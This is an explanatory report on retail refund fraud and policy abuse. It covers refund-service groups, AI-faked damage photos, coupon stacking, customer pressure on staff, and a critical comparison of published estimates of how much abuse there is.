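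Delaying a refund until the warehouse confirms the return does not stop false claims if someone has bribed the worker who confirms it. In the bribery case, Amazon said that four warehouse workers recorded returns of products that never came back. Together they approved 361 returns worth about $426,000, or nearly $1,200 per return.

In April 2025, a federal judge in Seattle ordered REKK's leader and the four workers to pay more than $2.4 million. The leader owed $2 million of this, half of it for infringing Amazon's trademark. These were default judgments, which a court enters when defendants do not respond, so Amazon did not have to prove its account at trial. REKK advertised that it had refunded over 100,000 orders from various retailers, but it may have exaggerated to attract customers.

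According to Amazon's *Dismantling the fraud-as-a-service industry*, Lithuanian authorities arrested the operator in March 2025, a month before the judgment, and seized about €6 million in assets. The seizure probably hurt more than the damages because it was roughly three times as large and did not depend on the defendant choosing to pay.

Amazon sued five more groups in September 2025 and reports that all of them either closed or promised to stop targeting it. A promise to stop targeting Amazon does little to protect other retailers. Amazon's *Exposing the criminal networks behind refund fraud* also describes criminal cases, including ten indictments connected with one group and a three-year prison sentence for an operator of another.

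The business continued after these cases. Amazon's *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in April, accuses a group called RBK of stealing over $4 million in products. Shopifreaks (2026), an e-commerce news site, reports that RBK charged 15% to 30% and allegedly used fake police reports about missing packages to persuade customer service to pay.

Demanding more paperwork can burden honest customers more than dishonest ones. A shop may ask for a police report to discourage false claims, but a refund service can forge reports for all its clients. An honest customer has to contact the police about a missing parcel and wait for the report.

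### AI-made photographs of damage

When a customer claims damage without returning the item, a photograph is often the main check. Image generators now let customers fake one without damaging anything or knowing how to edit pictures. *AI Food Fraud* (Clark, 2026) describes a rise in fake complaints to British hospitality businesses from people using AI-generated images to get refunds and free meals. *Deepfake food fraud threatens global brands* (Hyslop, 2026) warns food manufacturers of the same risk.

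Food is an easy target for refund abuse because a restaurant can't usefully ask for a cold meal back. By the time the meal was returned, it might have changed too much for anyone to check the complaint.

Chinese shopping platforms have a refund-only rule, which lets a buyer ask for a refund without returning the goods. If the seller refuses, the buyer can ask the platform to intervene, and the platform may refund the buyer anyway. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, says the rule was meant to make it cheaper for consumers to assert their rights. But Wu thinks some platforms favour buyers too much when they review claims and decide who must prove what.

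Wu was speaking to Xiao (2026) for *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *Workers' Daily* about fake AI pictures in refund claims. The article also reports that the county court in Hengshan, Hunan province, convicted a man of fraud. He had used AI to make pictures of rotten or mouldy durians and other expensive fruit, claimed refunds on more than 100 orders worth over 16,000 yuan (a little more than $2,000), and resold the fruit, which was in good condition.

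The average order was worth roughly 160 yuan, so few sellers would have thought one worth investigating. The pattern of claims was much stronger evidence than any single picture. The man also resold the fruit, which contradicted his claim that it had rotted. A seller with only one suspicious photograph has neither kind of evidence.

One clothing seller in Xiao's report spotted a photo that was probably fake. The buyer had asked for a refund because of the size, and the two agreed that the buyer would cut up the garment and keep it. In the photo, the cut had neat, regular teeth, and the garment's bow and pattern were missing. An AI tool also suggested that someone had manipulated the photo.

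When the seller listed the problems, the buyer dropped the request at once. The next day, the buyer applied again and asked the platform to step in. The seller refused, but the platform paid. The seller told Xiao that refusing refunds can also bring bad reviews and complaints, which lower a shop's rating and make it less visible to other buyers.

A porcelain seller who caught a buyer faking damage received threats. The seller needed a packing video from a courier, advice from the police and repeated contact with the platform to deal with that one order, and the shop listed nothing new for several days.

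Wang Jialin, a lawyer whom Xiao interviewed, gives two reasons why sellers struggle to prove that a picture is false. Platforms often compress photographs during upload, which can destroy information about their origin. Sellers who appeal face scripted customer service and mechanical reviews, with no effective way to reach a human reviewer. If the platform finds fraud but only bans the account, the buyer can open another.

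Detection software can help sellers choose which claims to examine, but it would be risky to refuse refunds on its result alone. If 40 of 1,000 damage photographs are fake, a program that flags 90% of fakes and 5% of genuine photographs will flag 36 fakes and 48 genuine ones, so most of the customers it flags are honest. These rates are invented, but the same thing happens with any fairly accurate program when fakes are rare. A seller would need to know both error rates, measured on compressed photographs like those buyers submit.

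### What each check can prove

Shops and carriers can collect better evidence before anyone complains. Each kind answers a narrow question:

| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery photograph | The parcel reached a particular doorstep | Who picked it up, and what was inside |
| Location data | The courier's scanner was near the address | Which door the courier chose, and what happened afterwards |
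| One-time code | Someone with the customer's code took part in the handover | Whether the contents were complete and intact |
| Packing video | What went into the box, and how it looked | Loss or damage on the way |
| Human review | Whether the available records agree with the claim | Anything that no record captured |

A photograph of a parcel on a step is weaker evidence of delivery than one that includes the recipient. Visa's 2022 notice lists photographs of the cardholder receiving the goods among its examples of evidence against a fraud dispute, but most doorstep photographs don't show this. Adding location data to a photograph helps rule out delivery to the wrong street, though it may not distinguish between two flats in the same building.

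A one-time code is better evidence that the parcel reached the right person. The shop sends the customer a short number, and the courier completes the delivery only after getting it from them. This fails if nobody is there to receive the parcel, or if the courier gets the code by phone and leaves the box outside. The extra step makes sense for expensive items such as laptops but would be a nuisance for cheap ones such as mugs.

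Packing video is most useful when a customer says that something was missing from the box. The recording has to show the items and the shipping label in one continuous shot, or the customer can reasonably say that it shows another order. Video is less useful against a damage claim, because a plate that was intact when packed may have broken in transit. It helps the shop blame the carrier, but it doesn't show that the customer lied.

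Human reviewers are too expensive to examine every claim. Wu suggests that software should handle ordinary small claims first and pass a claim to a person if the buyer claims often, has a new account or placed a large order. The reviewer would compare the shipping video, the original product pictures and the carrier's documents.

A system like this should have caught the Hengshan buyer well before the hundredth claim, if the platform could link the claims to one person. Checking new accounts makes it harder for banned customers to start again, but it delays refunds for honest newcomers. Counting a customer's claims is a simple form of the customer scoring that many retailers use.

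Even if an AI support agent can look up the carrier's record and the customer's earlier claims, the photograph of the damage still comes from the customer, who has the most to gain from faking it.

### What honest customers lose

Honest customers cannot always prove their claims. If a thief takes a parcel from the porch, the shop may still have a genuine photograph of it at the right address. A parent may throw away a broken glass before thinking to photograph it. Customers who do have proof must spend time finding it, and they go without the goods and the money while the shop decides.

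A shop's records can also be wrong. In January 2026, Amazon settled a class action by customers who said it had failed to refund them properly for returned goods. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Settles Refund Class Row in Deal Valued at $1 Billion* (2026) reports $600 million in refunds and more than $300 million in further payments, along with improvements to how Amazon handles returns.

Some of those customers said Amazon had charged them for items they had properly returned. Amazon argued that customers had agreed to its policies, including a possible charge if they missed the return deadline, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Agrees to Settle Class Action Lawsuit Alleging Incorrect Denials of Refunds*. The case concerned returns rather than missing parcels, but customers face a similar difficulty in both because the shop holds most of the records and also decides whether to pay.

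The price of the item affects how much proof is reasonable. If a shop asks for a police report over a $12 mug, many honest customers will give up along with the liars. The shop will pay out less, partly because some customers who are owed refunds won't get them.

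## Discounts, credits and goodwill payments

Some customers get a better price by using offers in ways the shop did not plan for, or persuade an employee to give something away. This kind of policy abuse doesn't involve a returned or missing parcel. A shop can work out in advance what a discount rule will cost and rewrite the rule if the cost is too high. It has less control over a goodwill payment because the decision depends on how one employee judges one customer.

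### Repeated new-customer offers

A shop that takes $15 off a first order expects to earn the money back on later orders. If the same person claims the discount from several accounts, the shop gives up $15 each time but gains at most one customer.

Let *C* be the cost of the offer, *M* the later profit from a genuine new customer and *r* the share of claims that come from people who have claimed before. If those people bring in nothing extra, the offer pays for itself only when:

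(1 − *r*)*M* > *C*

If each newcomer brings in $25 of later profit (an invented figure), the $15 offer loses money once more than 40% of claims are repeats. The real limit is lower, because some newcomers would have bought without the offer.

PayPal ran this kind of promotion in 2021, paying $5 or $10 to people who signed up. The Paypers' *PayPal identifies 4.5 million illegitimate accounts* (2022) reports that the company later found 4.5 million accounts it believed were illegitimate. Bot farms, which use software to open accounts in bulk, had created many of them, according to Finextra's *PayPal reveals 4.5 million accounts were ‘illegitimate’, shares plummet*.

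Even if every one of those accounts had collected $10, PayPal would have paid out $45 million. The accounts also inflated PayPal's apparent growth while it was aiming for 750 million active accounts. It gave up that target, and its shares fell by 25%. But PayPal had also reported disappointing profits and predicted slower growth, so the fake accounts explain only part of the fall.

Single-use codes limit the loss when a customer posts a code online, because only one stranger can use it, whereas anyone can use a general code such as a word printed in an advertisement. They don't stop a person with ten accounts from receiving ten codes. To prevent that, the shop needs account linking, which means comparing payment cards, delivery addresses and devices to find accounts that probably belong to one customer.

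Flatmates share an address and couples often share a card, so a shop that refuses every new account with a matching address or card will turn away real new customers. It could instead hold back the reward until the return deadline for the first order has passed. Someone with ten accounts would then have to buy and keep something on each one to collect all ten rewards.

### Coupons and price matching

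Many shops accept coupons, and many promise to match a competitor's price. Suppose a shop buys boots for $65 and sells them for $100. It offers a 20% coupon, and a competitor sells the same boots for $78.

| Rules applied | Customer pays | Shop's margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $35 |
| Coupon only | $80 | $15 |
| Price match only | $78 | $13 |
| Price match, then coupon | $62.40 | −$2.60 |

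Each rule on its own leaves the shop a profit, but the shop loses money on every pair if it matches the price and then accepts the coupon. If it applied the coupon first and then matched the competitor, the customer would pay $78 and the shop would still make $13. The shop may never have decided which rule comes first, especially if one person ran the coupon campaign and another set the price-match policy.

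A margin floor prevents the loss by setting a minimum price based on what the item cost the shop. With a floor of $68, the checkout would not charge less than that, whatever discounts the customer combined.

A cap on combined offers limits the total discount instead. A 30% cap would keep these boots from selling below $70, but it would also let another pair that cost the shop $75 sell for $70. Shops can tell customers about a cap, but few would want to publish a margin floor, since it reveals what they pay their suppliers. It makes sense to announce the cap and keep the floor in the checkout software.

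Price matching also invites false claims. The competitor's listing may be for a used item or a different model, or the customer may have altered the screenshot. If nobody checks, the customer can in effect set the price. An employee can take a minute to open the competitor's page and confirm that the same item is in stock at that price.

Partial returns cause a similar problem. Suppose the shop takes $30 off orders of at least $150, and a customer buys a $100 coat and a $50 lamp for $120. If the customer returns the lamp and the shop refunds $50, the customer has paid $70 for the coat without spending the required amount. Dividing the discount between the items in proportion to their prices reduces the refund to $40. A stricter shop would withdraw the discount and refund only $20. Many honest customers return part of an order, so the shop should explain how it calculates these refunds before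 they buy.

### Pricing errors, points and store credit

Sometimes the shop makes the mistake, as when an employee leaves out a zero and lists a $900 laptop for $90. A customer who buys one laptop may think the price is a promotion, but a customer who orders 20 has probably noticed the error. Neither has said anything false, so buying at the mistaken price is a borderline case of policy abuse.

A shop's terms can say that an order is only an offer to buy, which the shop accepts when it sends the goods. The shop can then cancel an order with an obvious pricing error before dispatch. This protects it against selling a laptop for $90, but less clearly for $760, which could be a sale price. Prices that a chatbot invents for one customer raise further legal questions. It is safer to stop errors before they reach customers, for example by requiring a second employee to confirm any price cut of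 more than half.

Loyalty points create a smaller loophole. If a shop awards 5% of the price in points, a $400 purchase earns $20 in points. A customer who spends the points and then returns the purchase keeps $20 of goods without paying for them. The shop can delay the points until the return deadline passes, or deduct their value from the refund.

Credit sold below its face value adds a further discount, which a margin floor won't account for if it treats the credit as ordinary money. Suppose the shop sells $100 gift cards for $90 in a December promotion. A customer who uses this credit to buy the boots at $62.40 has effectively paid $56.16, so the shop's loss grows from $2.60 to $8.84.

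Shops have good reason not to let customers buy gift cards with other gift cards. If the cards sell at a 10% discount, each round would add 11% to the balance, and five rounds would turn $100 of credit into $169. Refunds on goods bought with credit should also be paid as credit, because otherwise a customer could buy a $100 card for $90 and turn it into $100 in cash.

### Why people claim more than they should

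Rules like these leave little room for argument at the checkout. Complaints are harder to handle because an employee has to decide whether the grievance is real and how much compensation it deserves.

Some businesses offer a service guarantee, which promises compensation if the customer is dissatisfied. The loosest guarantees require only the customer's word. One Hampton Inn guest repeatedly claimed under the hotel chain's guarantee, and wrote on a comment card that he liked the hotel because it was free.

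*Consumer cheating on service guarantees* (Wirtz and Kum, 2004) tested what leads people to cheat on service guarantees. Across three studies, the amount people could gain had no effect on cheating, but those who intended to buy from the firm again cheated less. In the studies that measured these factors, people cheated less if they had stronger morals, were satisfied with the service or paid close attention to how they appeared to others. People who scored high on Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate others for personal gain, cheated more. Their cheating also depended on combinations of circumstances, such as how much they could gain and how easy it was to claim.

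If these results hold for shops, halving the compensation would halve the loss from each act of cheating but wouldn't make most people more honest. The finding on repeat customers fits the game theory behind Myntra's instant refunds, since someone who plans to come back has more to lose.

Wirtz and McColl-Kennedy (2010) used actual claims, customer interviews and three experiments to study customers who had a genuine grievance but asked for too much. People were more likely to overclaim if they thought the compensation, the complaint process or their personal treatment was unfair. They also overclaimed more against large firms than small ones, and more in a one-time transaction than in an established relationship. Claiming more did not leave them more satisfied with how the firm had put things right.

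Shops have a practical reason to be polite and quick, because a customer who has waited on hold for an hour over a broken $12 mug may decide that the shop owes them more than $12. Large online retailers are especially exposed because of their size and their many one-time customers.

In *Three Essays on Opportunistic Claiming Behavior in a Services Setting*, Khantimirov (2015) asked 136 people how much they thought a hypothetical airline passenger would claim for lost luggage containing about $150 worth of belongings. When the consequences were mild, the average answer was $158, and 19% of participants named more than $150. When the consequences were severe, the average rose to $221, and 71% named more than $150.

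People may find it easier to admit to inflating a claim when asked about someone else's, but their answers are still guesses about an imaginary passenger. A higher claim isn't necessarily dishonest, either, since Chris may reasonably want compensation for the trouble as well as the belongings. Khantimirov acknowledges that customers may include lost time and inconvenience. The experiment shows that people expect larger claims after a worse failure, but it cannot distinguish greed from a broader idea of fair compensation.

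Others complain when nothing has gone wrong. Reynolds and Harris (2005), in *When service failure is not service failure*, analysed interviews with 104 customers who had knowingly made a false complaint within the previous six months. They sorted them into four groups:

- **One-off complainants**
- **Opportunistic complainants**
- **Conditioned complainants**
- **Professional complainants**

The researchers also identified six main motives, including getting something for free. Everyone they interviewed had made a false complaint, so the study describes how such people behave but doesn't measure how common they are.

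### How many complaints are false

Surveys of customer lying can include lies that cost the business nothing, such as telling a waiter that a bad meal was lovely. In research at BI Norwegian Business School, 92% of 2,060 consumers admitted to having lied to a business about their experiences at least once, according to CXM's *Truth Hurts?* (2018), but some had lied to avoid an awkward moment with an employee.

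*Unfounded Versus Dishonest Complaints* (Joosten and Horváth, 2025) used expert judgments instead of confessions. It studied 226 case files from a Dutch arbitration service for disputes over furniture, floors, kitchens and similar purchases. In each case, an industry expert had inspected the product and a three-member committee had ruled on the dispute. The files contained 601 separate complaints about quality, of which 217 had no basis in fact or went beyond the facts.

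| Why the complaint was unfounded | Number | Example | Was the customer lying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistook a normal feature for a fault | 111 | Light and dark patches in a good carpet | Probably not |
| Exaggerated a real problem | 76 | "A very large number" of hollow tiles, when there was one | Unclear |
| Blamed the seller wrongly | 30 | A glass table that cracked "spontaneously" after six years | Probably |

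Earlier researchers often treated unfounded complaints as dishonest. Joosten and Horváth dispute this because about half of the unfounded complaints they studied looked like honest mistakes. Customers with unfounded complaints were also no more likely to demand extra money for costs or distress. They did so in 19% of files that contained an unfounded complaint and 28% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

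Their estimate that 30% to 49% of the unfounded complaints were dishonest is less convincing. The upper figure counts every exaggeration as a lie, but the lower figure would be 14%, based on their own table, if every exaggeration was sincere. A range of 14% to 49% of the unfounded complaints is about 5% to 18% of all 601 complaints.

Complaints to a shop could easily be dishonest more often than those in the study. The average case there was worth €6,600 and went before an expert, so dishonest customers had good reason not to file one. A shop that pays for broken mugs on request has no expert to deter them. Joosten and Horváth also say that dishonesty may be more common in complaints made only to the seller.

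They recommend that staff reject an unfounded complaint by explaining what is wrong with it, without accusing the customer of lying. If the mistake seems honest, the shop can offer a partial refund or a discount on a future purchase. This seems sensible for a €3,000 sofa, but for small complaints an employee would have to guess who is honest from a short conversation, and would end up giving good liars the discount too.

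### What persuades an employee

Li, Wang and Hamari (2021), in *Frontline employees’ compliance with fuzzy requests*, describe "fuzzy" requests as pervasive in service work. A fuzzy request, such as asking to return a shirt two days late, falls slightly outside company policy but isn't outrageous. The employee could reasonably say yes or no, so the customer's manner can affect the answer.

Khantimirov found that front-line employees judged a complaint more legitimate if the customer seemed trustworthy or attractive. Neither trait shows whether the complaint is true. An experienced liar may seem more trustworthy than an honest person who is nervous about complaining.

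People also invent reasons for special treatment. Khantimirov quotes a 2013 *Cosmopolitan* article that advised hotel guests to mention a birthday or anniversary if other attempts to get an upgrade failed. The desk clerk can't easily check the claim and might feel mean for asking.

Anger produces less consistent results. In *When and Why a Squeakier Wheel Gets More Grease*, Glikson, Rees and colleagues had business students in Israel and Singapore play a bank employee. Each read a customer's complaint about a fee and decided how much compensation to pay. The complaint had two versions with the same grievance, but one was angrier and had more exclamation marks.

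| Average payment | Milder anger | Fiercer anger |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | $132 | $259 |
| Singapore | $218 | $76 |

The researchers attribute the difference to power distance, the degree to which people accept inequalities of status. They found a similar pattern among 131 American MBA students when they measured each student's own attitude. Students who were less accepting of hierarchy paid fiercely angry customers more because they felt threatened, while those who were more accepting found the anger inappropriate and paid less.

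The researchers measured the feeling of threat partly by asking whether the customer would harm the company's reputation or tell others about the complaint. The experiment is therefore relevant to threats of bad reviews, although the customer never made such a threat. When the researchers reduced the sense of threat in a further study, participants who disliked hierarchy paid more to the milder customer. An employee who knows the company won't blame them for a bad review may find it easier to refuse.

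The participants were students who read a complaint without facing an angry customer or risking a job. In a national survey of retail employees, a domineering customer made staff less likely to grant an ambiguous return request, while a friendly one tended to get more help. Employees who were more eager to avoid conflict also tended to handle these requests in a friendlier way. Shouting is probably a poor strategy in most shops, but it may work on employees who feel unprotected.

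### How often staff give in

Researchers have rarely measured how often shop staff grant refunds that the rules forbid. The best direct evidence on unearned favours comes from a study of public buses in Queensland, Australia. In *The Colour of a Free Ride*, Mujcic and Frijters (2021) sent testers onto buses with empty travel cards to ask drivers for a free ride. The bus company's rules mostly discouraged this, but close to two-thirds of the drivers agreed, according to Warwick Business School's *White passengers more likely to get a free ride, research shows*.

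The experiment, designed to measure racial bias, covered 1,552 attempts. Drivers let white testers ride 72% of the time and black testers 36%. Business clothes and army uniforms did not remove the gap but did narrow it, so signs of status that have nothing to do with the fare can bring favours.

When the researchers also showed drivers photographs of the testers and asked what they would do, 86% said they would let the black tester ride, more than twice the share of black testers who actually got on. Surveys that ask employees how they handle requests may be just as unreliable.

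Credit card customers report even higher success rates. LendingTree's *84% of cardholders who asked for a lower APR got one* (2026) describes a survey of people who asked their card company for a concession. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Most cardholders who asked for lower interest rates got them, survey finds* (2026) adds results from the survey, including those for late fees. Khantimirov also cites a newspaper report that 912 of 5,000 airline passengers admitted lying to get a free upgrade, and 44% of those said it worked.

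| Request | Share granted | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Free bus ride with an empty card | Nearly two-thirds | Testers' records |
| Waived late fee on a credit card | 92% | Customers' memories |
| Lower interest rate on a credit card | 84% | Customers' memories |
| Free flight upgrade, after lying | 44% | Passengers' confessions |

The card figures are poor evidence that staff give in easily, because companies often plan these concessions. According to Fortune (2017), card companies often let their representatives grant a certain number of waivers a year, but only to customers who ask. Nearly 4 in 10 cardholders in the LendingTree survey said they had received a waiver or a lower rate without speaking to a representative.

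The upgrade figure is closer to a measure of policy abuse, since those passengers lied, but they reported their own success and may have exaggerated it. The bus drivers had only a few seconds to decide and gave away a cheap ride, while a shop assistant has more time and may be asked for $200.

Together, these figures do not give a reliable success rate for dishonest refund requests, but they do show that human staff do not always follow the rules. An AI agent that customers talk into a discount one time in ten might do worse than a careful clerk or better than an average one. A shop would have to send the same testers to its AI agent and its human staff to find out.

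### Limits on discretion

A shop can limit how much each employee may give away. For example, a clerk might approve goodwill payments of up to $20 and a supervisor up to $100, while only the store manager could approve more. The retailer that caught employees refunding themselves set its limit at £9.

Joosten and Horváth suggest offering a fixed amount with little room for negotiation. Customers who want more have to explain why to a manager, and some dishonest customers will avoid doing that. The manager also hears the story without having spent 20 minutes with an upset customer. But if managers usually approve these requests to end the argument, customers will learn to ask for a manager immediately.

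As with small damage claims, repeated payments add up. A customer who gets $20 every week costs the shop $1,040 a year without any clerk exceeding the limit. Joosten and Horváth recommend a central database of compensation payments that all complaint staff can check. The shop could use it to set a yearly limit for each customer.

The same record also helps when a customer keeps repeating a refused request. Suppose each clerk has a 30% chance of granting a doubtful request and doesn't know about earlier refusals. The chance that three clerks all refuse is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so a customer who asks all three has a 66% chance of success. If the first clerk records the refusal and the reason, the next one can see that the shop has already considered the request. An honest customer with new evidence should still get a fresh decision.

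Recorded reasons also let managers compare employees. A clerk who gives away three times as much as colleagues may be too generous, handle the hardest complaints or be paying friends. In the survey of retail employees, staff's sense of how much flexibility they had affected whether they granted fuzzy requests, but expecting punishment did not. Clear limits are therefore likely to work better than warnings about discipline.

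Finally, a shop can set a goodwill budget for a team. If clerks handle 200 complaints a week and can give $20 for each, they could pay out $4,000 without breaking a rule. A weekly budget of $600 limits the loss however persuasive the customers are. But an honest customer who complains on Friday may get nothing because Monday's customers used up the money. A manager can keep a reserve for serious cases, but someone still has to decide which cases are serious.

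## How much abuse there is

Published estimates of fraudulent or abusive returns run from about 2% to 15% of all returns. The difference matters because a lenient return rule makes money only while abuse stays rare. Most of these estimates come from companies that sell protection against abuse, and the companies don't all count the same things.

### Where the main estimates come from

Appriss Retail's *2024 Consumer Returns in the Retail Industry* (2024), prepared with the consulting firm Deloitte, gives the highest figure, putting fraudulent and abusive returns and claims at 15.14% of American returns by value, or $103 billion of $685 billion. Appriss serves 60 of the 100 largest retailers in the United States, so it could take rates from real transactions and scale them up with Census Bureau sales figures. The figure is not a measure of proven fraud, because transaction records can show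 an unusual pattern of returns but not whether a customer wore a coat before returning it.

In its press release, Appriss Retail described the whole 15.14% as returns by customers who knew the item did not qualify for a refund. The 2026 edition gives a similar total for 2025, 14.2% or $100 billion of $706 billion, but describes it very differently. Appriss Retail attributes 12% to excessive but legitimate returns and only 2% to fraud, and adds that most customers in the larger group don't realize they are doing anything wrong. If that is true, Appriss Retail was wrong earlier to describe nearly the same share of returns as knowing fraud.

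The National Retail Federation's *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025), produced with Happy Returns, reports that merchants put the fraudulent share of their returns at 9% on average. The Federation, the American retailers' trade association, surveyed 358 people who work in e-commerce at merchants with revenue of at least $500 million. It asked them roughly what percentage of their company's returns were fraudulent, excluding bracketing and wardrobing. The average covers only respondents whose companies track such incidents. Some of them may have looked the number up, while others probably guessed.

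In earlier Federation surveys, executives at 60 leading retailers estimated that about 5.5% of returns were fraudulent (Fortune, 2014), and a year later retailers estimated that about 3.5% of holiday returns were (Fortune, 2015). Fraud may well have grown since then, but the rise from 5.5% to 9% is poor evidence of it, because the Federation surveyed different kinds of people and the retail business had changed.

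The lowest recent total, about 2.2% of returns, comes from research by ReBound Returns, which handles returns for retailers. InternetRetailing reported it in *Around 2.2% of returns in 2025 have been fraudulent* (2025). ReBound Returns' *Retailers Lose £29 Million to Returns Fraud Across 1 Million Orders* gives a newer figure of 3.9%, based on a million returns between July 2025 and May 2026, with rates of 6.6% in Poland and 5.3% in Denmark. The increase may reflect different clients or different rules for flagging a return, as well as more fraud.

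| Estimate | Share of returns | Method | Includes wardrobing | Number or value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appriss Retail, 2024 | 15.14% | Clients' transactions, scaled up | Yes | Value |
| Appriss Retail, 2025 | 14.2% | Clients' transactions, scaled up | Yes | Value |
| Appriss Retail, 2025, fraud only | 2% | Clients' transactions, scaled up | No | Value |
| National Retail Federation, 2025 | 9% | Estimates by e-commerce staff | No | Unclear |
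| National Retail Federation, 2014 | About 5.5% | Estimates by executives | Unclear | Unclear |
| ReBound, 2025 | 2.2% | Its own returns data | Probably | Unclear |
| ReBound Returns, 2025–26 | 3.9% | Flags on a million returns | Probably | Number |

Appriss sells screening software, and Happy Returns and ReBound sell returns services. All three benefit if retailers worry about fraud, which is a good reason to be wary of a high figure. But commercial interest can't explain all of the difference between the estimates, because ReBound has the same interest and published the lowest total.

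### Why they differ so much

The definition of abuse affects the estimates most. Appriss's total for 2025 falls from 14.2% to 2% when it excludes customers who return too much without committing what Appriss calls fraud. The 14.2% is therefore the wrong figure for a retailer who wants to know how many customers lie.

The Federation's 9% and Appriss's 2% are for the same year and both leave out bracketing and wardrobing, which makes the gap between them harder to explain. Part of the reason may be that the Federation surveyed people who work in e-commerce, where customers can send back an empty box, while Appriss also covers physical shops.

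In Appriss's own breakdown, goods bought online and taken back to a store make up 29% of American returns by value, and goods both bought and returned online make up another 19%. If 9% of all these returns were fraudulent, they alone would make up about 4.3% of total returns, more than double Appriss's figure. If the 9% applied only to goods both bought and returned online, the fraudulent ones would make up about 1.7% of the total. That would fit Appriss's figure only if there were almost no fraud in stores, where people return stolen goods and use false receipts. The sales channel probably explains some of the gap, and the rest may come from guesswork or from fraud that Appriss's system misses.

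Whether returns are counted by number or by value can matter just as much. ReBound flagged nearly 39,000 returns and valued them at £29 million, or about £740 each. If the other 961,000 returns were worth £100 each (an invented figure), the flagged share would be 3.9% by number but 23% by value, and ReBound's low estimate would become higher than Appriss's.

ReBound's total may be unreliable, though. The highest average online order for any age group in the Federation's survey was $208, so an average of £740 per flagged return seems very high. Business Reporter's *Returns fraud is hiding in plain sight*, an article that ReBound sponsored, gives the total as nearly $30 million instead of £29 million, but even that comes to almost $770 per return. Either ReBound flags mostly luxury goods or the total is wrong.

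The same article acknowledges that the flagged value does not represent confirmed losses. Honest customers can be flagged, and a dress that was worn carefully and then returned can go unflagged. ReBound found that suspicious returns took a median of 18.8 days to come back, about twice the 9.5 days for ordinary ones. This difference would be useful if inspectors had identified the fraud independently, but the result would be partly circular if lateness helped trigger the flags.

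### Turning percentages into billions

*AI takes on return fraud as holiday returns surge* (Knutsson, 2025) estimates that American retailers lose $76.5 billion a year to return fraud. That is 9% of $849.9 billion, the National Retail Federation's forecast for all returns in 2025. The 9% is an estimate for online retailing, but the calculation applies it to shops too. It also assumes that a fraudulent return costs the retailer the full price, although a shop can often resell a dress that someone wore once or a stolen camera still in its box.

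Even the total value of returns is uncertain. For 2024, the Federation puts it at $890 billion and Appriss at $685 billion. Applied to Appriss's total for 2025, the same 9% would give a loss of about $64 billion.

Appriss Retail reaches a much larger sum, $796 billion in "total retail loss", by adding the full value of returned goods, $706 billion, to $90 billion of missing or spoiled stock. Most of the $706 billion is not a loss in the ordinary sense, because it includes goods that went straight back on sale, such as unworn shirts. The company estimates that retailers spend about $211 billion processing returns.

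In *Return to sender*, a University of Portsmouth report, Button, Cross and colleagues (2026) collected 494,267 posts from cybercrime forums and linked Telegram channels, then selected 128,356 for closer analysis. The posts are good evidence of how people commit refund fraud and sell it as a service, but they can't be used to measure what retailers lose. To estimate those losses, the report starts with the American figure of $103 billion and applies similar rates to the United Kingdom, which gives a range of £317 million to £5.76 billion a year, with a median of £2.3 billion.

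The top of that range is 18 times the bottom. The University of Portsmouth (2026) led its announcement with "up to £5.76 billion", while Retail Week used the median in its headline, *Refund fraud could cost retailers £2.3bn annually, with scammers taking 30% cuts*. Cifas, a British fraud prevention service that runs a database of known offenders, funded the research. These sums don't independently confirm that British retailers lose billions, because the calculation depends on the American rates being right and applying in Britain.

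### Shares of retailers and shares of returns

According to Appriss, 60% of retailers reported wardrobing in 2024. People could easily take this to mean that customers had worn 60% of returned clothes. In fact, the figure comes from a survey that asked 150 retail executives which kinds of fraud and abuse they had encountered:

| Kind of fraud or abuse | Executives who reported it |
|---|---|
| Wardrobing | 60% |
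| Returns of goods bought with stolen or fraudulent payment | 55% |
| Returns of stolen goods | 48% |
| Counterfeit receipts | 48% |
| Bracketing | 47% |
| Fraud or collusion by employees | 39% |

In a count of retailers that have encountered abuse, a retailer with one worn dress among a million returns counts the same as a retailer with 100,000 worn dresses. Large retailers handle so many returns that they should encounter almost every kind of abuse, even the rare ones. If one return in 1,000 were a worn garment, a shop with 10,000 returns a year would expect ten.

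In the Federation's 2014 survey, 78.2% of respondents had experienced return fraud by organized crime groups, but they estimated that fraud of all kinds made up only about 5.5% of returns.

These surveys also depend on what executives notice. Only 47% of the executives in the Appriss report mentioned bracketing, although merchants in the Federation's survey estimated that 23% of purchases included a bracketed item. Many of the other executives' companies probably also have customers who order two sizes, but the executives may not think of it as abuse or may have no system that counts it. Wardrobing is even harder to count when the returned item shows no sign of use.

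The Federation also reports that, among retailers that track such incidents, 71% said they had seen more customers overstate how many items they sent back, and 65% said they had seen more empty boxes. These figures don't show how large the increases were, since a retailer whose empty boxes rose from two a year to three would be among the 65%.

### What shoppers admit

Asking customers avoids the problem that retailers can't see most abuse, as long as customers answer truthfully. In the Federation's other 2025 survey, 2,006 people said which of these things they had done in the past year:

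| Behaviour | All respondents | Aged 18 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Bracketing | 36% | 53% |
| Wardrobing | 27% | 49% |
| Sending back fewer items than claimed | 21% | 37% |
| Returning a decoy instead of the real item | 20% | 39% |
| Tampering with the return label or tracking | 20% | 38% |
| Returning an empty box | 18% | 33% |

The Federation also reports that 62% admitted at least one costly or abusive behaviour. This total includes bracketing, so the share who abused a policy may be lower.

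If these answers are accurate, they give a rough estimate of the share of returns that involve abuse. The survey's age groups averaged between 4.8 and 7.7 online returns a year. If the overall average was 6.5 and everyone who admitted a behaviour did it once, wardrobing would make up about 4% of online returns. The four kinds of fraud at the bottom of the table would make up 3% to 12%, depending on how often one return involved several of them. Retail staff's estimate of 9% is within this range.

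These answers may be unreliable, however. Tampering with a shipping label takes more effort and knowledge than sending back fewer socks than promised, yet almost the same share of people admitted to each. One explanation is that the same dishonest customers commit every kind of abuse. Another is that some respondents clicked through the survey without reading it. If a tenth of all respondents chose yes or no at random, about 5% of the sample would "admit" to posting an empty box even if nobody had done it. Careless answers inflate the reported rates of rare behaviours most, because far more people can wrongly say yes than can wrongly say no.

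Embarrassment works in the opposite direction. Some people who have committed fraud will deny it, even in an anonymous survey.

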